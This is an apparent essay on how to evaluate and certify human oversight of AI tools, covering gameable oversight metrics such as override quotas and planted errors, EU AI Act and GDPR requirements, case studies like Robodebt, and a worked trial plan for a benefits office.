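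The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for cheating in Chicago's public schools, where test results had consequences for schools and pupils, by searching for classes with unexpected jumps in scores and suspicious patterns of answers. In 2003, they estimated that teachers or administrators had seriously cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that relatively small changes in incentives strongly affected how often this happened. When the schools retested more than 100 classes in 2002, scores fell sharply in classes where the method had indicated cheating was likely, but classes with large gains and no suspicious answers kept their gains. Test scores could still be used to identify good teaching, provided that someone checked them independently.

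### Meeting a target without judgement

Employers who worry that staff approve an AI tool's outputs without properly checking them are likely to consider an override quota, a minimum review time, or a bonus for catching errors.

If the hospital requires 15 overrides in every 100 scans, the radiologist who overrode the tool on nine needs six more. If she picks them at random from the 91 outputs she accepted, 16 of which were wrong, she will fix about one error and change about five correct answers to wrong ones. Her accuracy will fall from 79 to about 75 per cent, yet she will look more independent. If the tool is wrong on only 2 per cent of scans, even a quota of five in 100 requires at least three needless overrides. If the software counts any edit as an override, she can meet the quota harmlessly by changing a few words in the report, but the count will no longer measure her oversight.

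A minimum review time is just as easy to satisfy, since a reviewer can open the scan and read her messages until the time is up. Even if she keeps looking, the extra time may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried several ways to help people find rare targets and found that forcing them to respond more slowly made no difference. One reason may be that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* from an experiment with 60 members of the public. If so, keeping a bored reviewer at the screen longer won't bring her attention back. A minimum of two or three seconds would at least stop people from accepting outputs they had no time to see, without delaying an expert who needs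 only four.

The evidence for bonuses is better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewarding some targets more than others helped people find rare ones, although how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the reward. The danger of bonuses depends on the payment rule. If the hospital pays her £10 for every error she catches and charges nothing for false alarms, she earns the most by rejecting everything. She would then catch all 20 errors in 1,000 outputs but also reject the 980 correct ones. If each false alarm costs her £1, she can expect to gain from rejecting an output only when she thinks the chance of an error is more than 1 in 11. The hospital can therefore set the charge to encourage as much caution as it wants.

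The hospital can still reward radiologists only for catching errors it knows about, and it planted most of those. A radiologist who learns to recognise planted errors by some small flaw can collect the bonus without checking anything else. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise the same concern about screeners who look for badly merged images instead of weapons. Radiologists could also warn one another about the week's planted errors.

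### Making scores harder to game

Defenders of metrics can accept all this and still argue that some targets are much harder to hit without doing the job. A reviewer can wait a minute or edit a report without checking it carefully. But catching varied, realistic errors that arrive unannounced, without raising too many false alarms, takes something close to the skill the hospital wants. The better response to Campbell and Goodhart may be to choose such measures and protect them from gaming.

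As one protection, the hospital could draw the errors from a large pool and change the mixture every few months, always holding back a few kinds that staff have never seen. If a radiologist catches 85 per cent of the familiar kinds and 50 per cent of the new ones, she has probably learned the particular errors in the test. Given Becker and colleagues' results, this gap could appear even if she was trying her hardest, so it would justify broader training but would not prove cheating.

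Planted errors also require some concealment. Staff wouldn't know which outputs contained them, but they should know that some do. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra images because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. Keeping the scoring rule secret would be worse than keeping the errors secret, because radiologists couldn't challenge a bad score. The hospital could publish the formula, including the weight it gives to false alarms, and disclose each planted error once it had served its purpose.

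Finally, the hospital could lower the stakes by using scores for feedback and training, not for decisions about pay. This removes most of the incentive to cheat, but it also makes people somewhat less motivated to do well. The airport rules are a reasonable compromise, since a low hit rate leads to training and a second test instead of dismissal. The second test also makes gaming less worthwhile, as the retests in Chicago did.

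None of this protects a measure of activity very well. However well a hospital conceals a minimum review time, it still rewards waiting.

### Three months in an ordinary job

Even a test that is well protected against cheating may differ from real work. Most reliance experiments study lay participants for about an hour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant. Each week, every tutor was supposed to review at least five of the assistant's conversations with the course's 159 students and comment on anything the assistant should have done differently. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops and handed out four questionnaires.

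The tutors found the work manageable but described it as "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore", and they brought it up less and less in their meetings as the term went on. They also couldn't tell whether it achieved anything. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the team used them only once, to revise the assistant's instructions in the ninth week. One tutor noticed the change, but the uncertainty persisted. With practice alone, only one tutor's self-rated mastery rose between the fifth and ninth weeks. After the researchers changed the interface and the assistant's instructions in the ninth week, the ratings rose for all but one tutor.

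A laboratory participant knows that the task will soon be over and that somebody will look at the results. Motivation seems to matter, since *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that more motivated people miss fewer rare targets. A test that brings out a person's best effort for an hour is weak evidence of how hard she will try in the tenth week of a job she thinks is pointless.

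Test designers also usually choose what people check. At the minimum rate, the eight tutors would have reviewed about 480 conversations in twelve weeks, while the assistant handled 2,493 interactions, too many for anyone to read them all. In the ninth week, the researchers added a filter that let tutors select conversations by features such as length. Tutors liked it because they could concentrate on the most interesting conversations, but an error in a dull one might then go unnoticed. Giving everyone the same 100 items can't reveal this problem, so a fuller assessment would also look at how people decide what to check.

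The most serious gap was the lack of an agreed standard. One tutor noticed that he had criticised something in one conversation and wanted the opposite in another, and the tutors asked for guidance to keep their comments consistent and fair. The researchers point out that nobody can measure how well overseers detect errors without first defining what counts as an error, and for questions such as how much of a hint to give a student, somebody has to choose. In a laboratory test the experimenter has already written the answer key, but a workplace may not have one until the managers write it, and a tutor with a poor score might simply disagree with them.

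The study is limited because its tutors were students on one course, little was at stake, and nobody measured how many of the assistant's errors they caught. It shows that the conditions for good oversight can deteriorate over a few months, but not that oversight itself got worse.

A hospital could check whether its radiologists' oversight declines after an AI tool arrives by planting errors at a steady rate from the first day. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 65 per cent between the first month and the sixth would take about 135 planted errors in each of those months. That is far too many for one radiologist, but a department of 20 would need only about seven each, or somewhat more if the radiologists differ widely in skill. The department could therefore detect an overall decline fairly quickly, but identifying which radiologists had declined would take much longer.

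## What the law requires and what an evaluation can show

A hospital may be able to tell that its radiologists as a group are overseeing an AI tool less well, without being able to tell which of them have got worse. European law addresses both the group's oversight and the individual's, but it doesn't specify how to measure either.

### Articles 14, 26 and 22

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops a system. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint the article as the EU adopted it in 2024. The provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

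- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use an output, or override it
- stop the system safely

The standard requires a tool to "enable" oversight. A tool could meet it if a competent radiologist would be able to oversee the tool, even if nobody at a particular hospital does.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support (SpringLex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, still requires competence. Because the article lists competence and training separately, a course certificate presumably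 isn't enough. The overseer can be an employee who uses the system for her own work, as the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained at the Dagstuhl seminar reported in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), *Challenges of Human Oversight*. The radiologist therefore counts as an overseer in law, even though stricter definitions would exclude her.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few days earlier. According to the trade association Leaseurope (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Software that ranks job applicants would fall in the first group, and a radiology tool that counts as a medical device would probably fall in the second. The amended Act also allows the European Commission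 to limit particular duties for products covered by safety laws that protect people equally well, so the rules for the radiology tool could still change.

The Act requires competence but doesn't say how to measure it. Harmonised standards, the technical documents that companies can follow to show compliance, were supposed to supply some of the missing detail. But European and international bodies were still drafting standards on oversight in 2025, and the 2026 regulation cites the delay in preparing standards as one reason for the amendments. Employers therefore still seem to have no official test to apply. Even when a standard is finished, following it will create only a presumption of compliance. In a dispute, a court would have to decide whether the oversight was effective, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*.

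One of the 2026 amendments also makes measurement less necessary. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now requires them to take measures to support its development. An employer can prove it has done so with a training calendar, whereas under the old duty it needed some idea of how much its staff knew.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. To stay outside the article, an organisation has to show that a person really took part in the decision. The article doesn't specify how much that person must do, but under guidelines that data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the involvement must be meaningful and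 not a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. If an office's staff nearly always follow a tool, the tool's output could therefore count in law as the decision.

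### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum expect tests of compliance to fall somewhere between a simple checklist and a full experiment. With a checklist, an auditor records whether the overseer has had adequate training, whether anyone has warned her about overtrusting the system, and whether there is a stop button. This costs little, but it doesn't show whether these measures work. A radiologist who has been warned about automation bias may still accept a wrong output. The list could also grow indefinitely, for example to cover the skills the overseer needs and the longest shift she may work. Without testable standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

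In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve. But it takes people who can design and interpret such studies, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. The organisation may have to repeat the work when the software or the staff change, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Experiments can also miss problems where there is no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so overseers might spot one kind of unfairness and miss another.

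Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists with experiments, running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear result. This would save money, but it would miss organisations that have a perfect checklist and poor oversight. For example, between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it. But the European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An auditor who asked whether staff could override the system would have ticked the box. It would be better to choose organisations for experiments by how much harm a failure could do, and to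 add a few at random.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues offer a more orderly account of what an evaluator should look for. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together make her morally responsible for reducing the risk, so effectiveness amounts to that responsibility plus fitting intentions.

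| Condition | What it means for the radiologist | How an evaluator could look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Her override really changes the report | Make test overrides and trace what happens to them |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the scan, the tool and the risk to see what to do | Check what the screen shows her, and test her on varied cases |
| Self-control | She can choose the right action and carry it out, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted | Compare her results early and late in a shift |
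| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected | Look at her incentives, and at whom her overrides help or harm |

Causal power is the easiest to observe. An overseer lacks it if she has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, and an engineer can find those without studying her. Intentions are the hardest to observe, and the Act contains little about them. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system when it ranks people of colour highly. No single override would prove his motive, though a comparison across many applicants might reveal a pattern.

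The two conditions in between are only partly observable. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge, and deliberately leave the word vague because different jobs demand different amounts. In practice, an evaluator will often judge whether an overseer knew enough by whether she noticed the problem. If she missed it, the evaluator can't tell from that alone whether she lacked knowledge, attention or goodwill. The evaluator could brief her on the fault and test her again, and then test her when she is rested. If she still misses the error, the evaluator has reason to suspect her motivation, though the scan may be too hard for her.

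Sterz and colleagues think a competent person is more likely to gain the knowledge she needs, keep her self-control and use her power well, but they don't include competence among the four conditions. On their account, a competent radiologist may still be an ineffective overseer if the hospital ignores her overrides. Evidence that an organisation satisfies Article 26(2) by appointing competent people is therefore not evidence that the oversight reduces risk.

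### Mistaken assumptions and the burden of proof

The TechDispatch paper lists twelve assumptions that organisations make too readily. Two concern the technology, including the belief that a system will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case. Seven concern how people and systems interact, including the beliefs that explanations improve oversight and that people and machines together do better than either alone. The other three are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions.

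Robodebt, an Australian system that ran from 2016 to 2019, shows why the last one matters. It compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A test of individual competence might have found little wrong with the staff, because they understood the system well enough to override it and in theory had the power to do so.

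The paper also describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Those who saw AI recommendations were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An evaluation of oversight therefore has to cover the employer as well as the overseer.

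Most of the paper's examples are failures chosen to illustrate a point, so they can't show how common such failures are. Some can also be interpreted in more than one way. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95 per cent of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers had automation bias or had checked the recommendations and found most of them reasonable.

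In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green goes further. After examining 41 policy documents, he argues that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the requirement can make a flawed system look acceptable without making it safer. He would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and he would let the public review the case before the system went into use.

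Sterz and colleagues think the evidence is more mixed. They cite cases in which people caught the errors of automated systems, and warn against giving up on human oversight before anyone has worked out what makes it effective. That is a fair reply to a general dismissal of oversight, but a much weaker one to Green's proposal, because if oversight works in some places and fails in others, an agency has even more reason to show whether its own oversight works.

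There is also the practical objection that nobody can observe ordinary work with a tool before it is in use. But an agency could meet Green's demand in stages, with a trial on old cases followed by a limited introduction. The burden of proof matters most when such a trial is inconclusive, as trials of oversight often will be.

### An evaluation plan for a benefits office

The working group on evaluation at the Dagstuhl seminar proposed measures for the organisation, the overseers and the software that supports them. These include the organisation's documentation and costs, the overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental workload, and how well the software helps them detect problems. The group also suggested comparing how the AI system performs with and without oversight, and recording how long interventions take and whether they follow the protocol. Adherence to protocol is the weakest of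 these measures, because an overseer who follows the rules may still mishandle a case they didn't foresee.

Suppose a city wants to use an AI tool that recommends whether to grant or refuse housing benefit, with caseworkers making the final decision. This is harder to evaluate than checking scans for bleeds, because the right answer depends partly on how people interpret the rules.

The office would first write down the claim it wants to establish, that caseworkers using the tool make fewer harmful mistakes than the tool would alone, and no more than they made before they had it. It would define a mistake as a decision that differs from the one two experienced colleagues reach after reading the whole file without seeing the tool's recommendation. If those two disagreed, a third would decide, and the office would report how often that happened. It would also have to say how bad each kind of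 mistake is. Suppose it states publicly that wrongly refusing a family in need is five times as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify.

The office would then make some overrides and follow them through to the payment system to check that they take effect. It would also ask whether managers have set targets that punish slow decisions, as in the Robodebt case.

It would then randomly divide 3,000 closed claims among three arrangements. At 20 minutes a file, the two expert readings would take 2,000 hours, which is roughly a year's work for one person. The results might look like this:

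| Arrangement | Wrong refusals per 1,000 claims | Wrong payments per 1,000 claims | Harm (refusals × 5 + payments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 60 | 40 | 340 |
| Caseworkers alone | 45 | 50 | 275 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 35 | 45 | 220 |

Oversight reduces the harm by 120 units compared with the tool alone, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 26 to 214. This is reasonable evidence that the caseworkers make the tool safer. Compared with caseworkers alone, the reduction is 55 units, with an interval from about −32 to 142, so caseworkers overseeing the tool might do more harm than caseworkers working without it.

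The city will go ahead if opponents have to prove that the tool does harm. If the city has to prove that the tool is safe, as Green proposes, it should wait for a larger trial, which would need about 5,000 claims in each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming an improvement of this size. The office's definition of harm also doesn't settle whether 35 wrong refusals per 1,000 claims is acceptable. The legal working group at Dagstuhl similarly said that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement.

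The average may also hide unfair treatment of some groups. If one claimant in 20 needs an interpreter, the trial has only about 50 such claims in each arrangement. At the average rate, fewer than two of them would be wrong refusals, so the trial could not distinguish even a doubled rate from chance. The office would have to include extra claims from groups it has reason to worry about.

Finally, the office would introduce the tool gradually. Each month, two colleagues would independently re-read a random sample of finished decisions, including ones that nobody appealed. The TechDispatch paper notes that with sampling, the harm may already have happened, and people outside the sample get no correction. Wrong refusals are the more serious mistake, so a second caseworker could check every refusal before the letter goes out. The second caseworker should decide without seeing the first decision.

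None of this certifies an individual caseworker, as Article 26(2) seems to require. For that, the office would need evidence about each person, such as seeded errors in her ordinary work, varied cases and entrustment decisions by several colleagues. Each kind of evidence supports a limited claim:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Training records and a completed checklist | The office has made the required arrangements | Anyone oversees the tool well |
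| Test overrides | Staff can change the outcome | They do so when they should |
| A quiz on the tool's known faults | Staff know where it tends to fail | They notice a failure on a busy day |
| Seeded errors | Staff catch these kinds of error at roughly this rate | They would catch kinds that nobody planted |
| Varied cases | Staff respond to the facts that the test changed | They respond properly to other facts |
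| Entrustment decisions | Several colleagues would trust her with this work | The colleagues are right, unless someone has checked them on known answers |
| Logs of time and overrides | Something unusual needs a closer look | Staff thought carefully |
| Written reasons | There are grounds for the decision that others can examine | Those grounds led to the decision |
| The randomised trial | Caseworkers reduced the tool's harm under trial conditions | A particular caseworker is competent, or ordinary work is as good |
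| Monthly re-reading | Recent decisions were wrong at roughly this rate | The next version of the tool will do as well |
| Successful appeals | Those decisions were wrong | The decisions nobody appealed against were right |

A sensible certificate would name the kind of claim and the version of the tool, and expire when either changed. It would state that a caseworker has shown no serious weakness on specified tests and that several colleagues trust her with this work. This is a weaker statement than "she is competent", but the office could defend it in court.

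### Fixing by design what a person must decide

Because evaluation is expensive and inconclusive, some researchers would rather depend less on the overseer's vigilance. In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) argue that monitoring becomes less reliable as automation improves, and that training and better interfaces can't fix this. They propose building the process around "Non-Delegable Junctures", steps that a person must do however capable the AI becomes. A step qualifies if the standards for doing it well are an expression of human authority, so that handing it to a machine would defeat its purpose.

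Their example is qualitative content analysis, a research method in which people sort passages of text into categories. Researchers must choose the concepts that matter, accept or reject each category, and discuss the finished categories with other people. One AI agent may suggest categories and a separate agent may apply them, but neither can change the approved versions. The software won't apply the categories until someone records that the discussion took place. An auditor can then see which choices people made and which the AI made.

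In the benefits office, the software could block a rejection letter until a caseworker had entered her own finding on hardship. She would have to enter it before seeing the tool's recommendation. The software could also let only people change the definition of hardship. An inspector could verify these rules by examining the software, without estimating how often caseworkers catch the tool's errors. The design would give good evidence that a person took part in each rejection, but not that she considered all the relevant data.

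Lehle and Kaesmayr acknowledge that their three junctures apply only to content analysis, that they have no empirical evidence of the effects, and that the design doesn't by itself amount to compliance with Article 14. Their case against monitoring is too strong. Airport screeners who know that software will show them fictional threats still catch most of those threats, so some designs seem to keep people attentive.

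A more serious limit is that a compulsory step guarantees only that somebody acted. A caseworker with 60 files to finish could type "no hardship" in each one, and her record would look as good as a careful colleague's. Even a careful caseworker can be wrong. The compulsory steps narrow the problem of measuring competence, but the office would still need to find out whether the people carrying them out judge well.

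The idea also fits some decisions much better than others. It is partly up to people to decide what counts as hardship, and there is a good argument that officials answerable to the public should do so. But whether a scan shows a bleed doesn't depend on anyone's authority. If a tool became better than radiologists at finding bleeds, a rule that a radiologist must always decide could harm patients, and the hospital would need some other reason to keep the rule.
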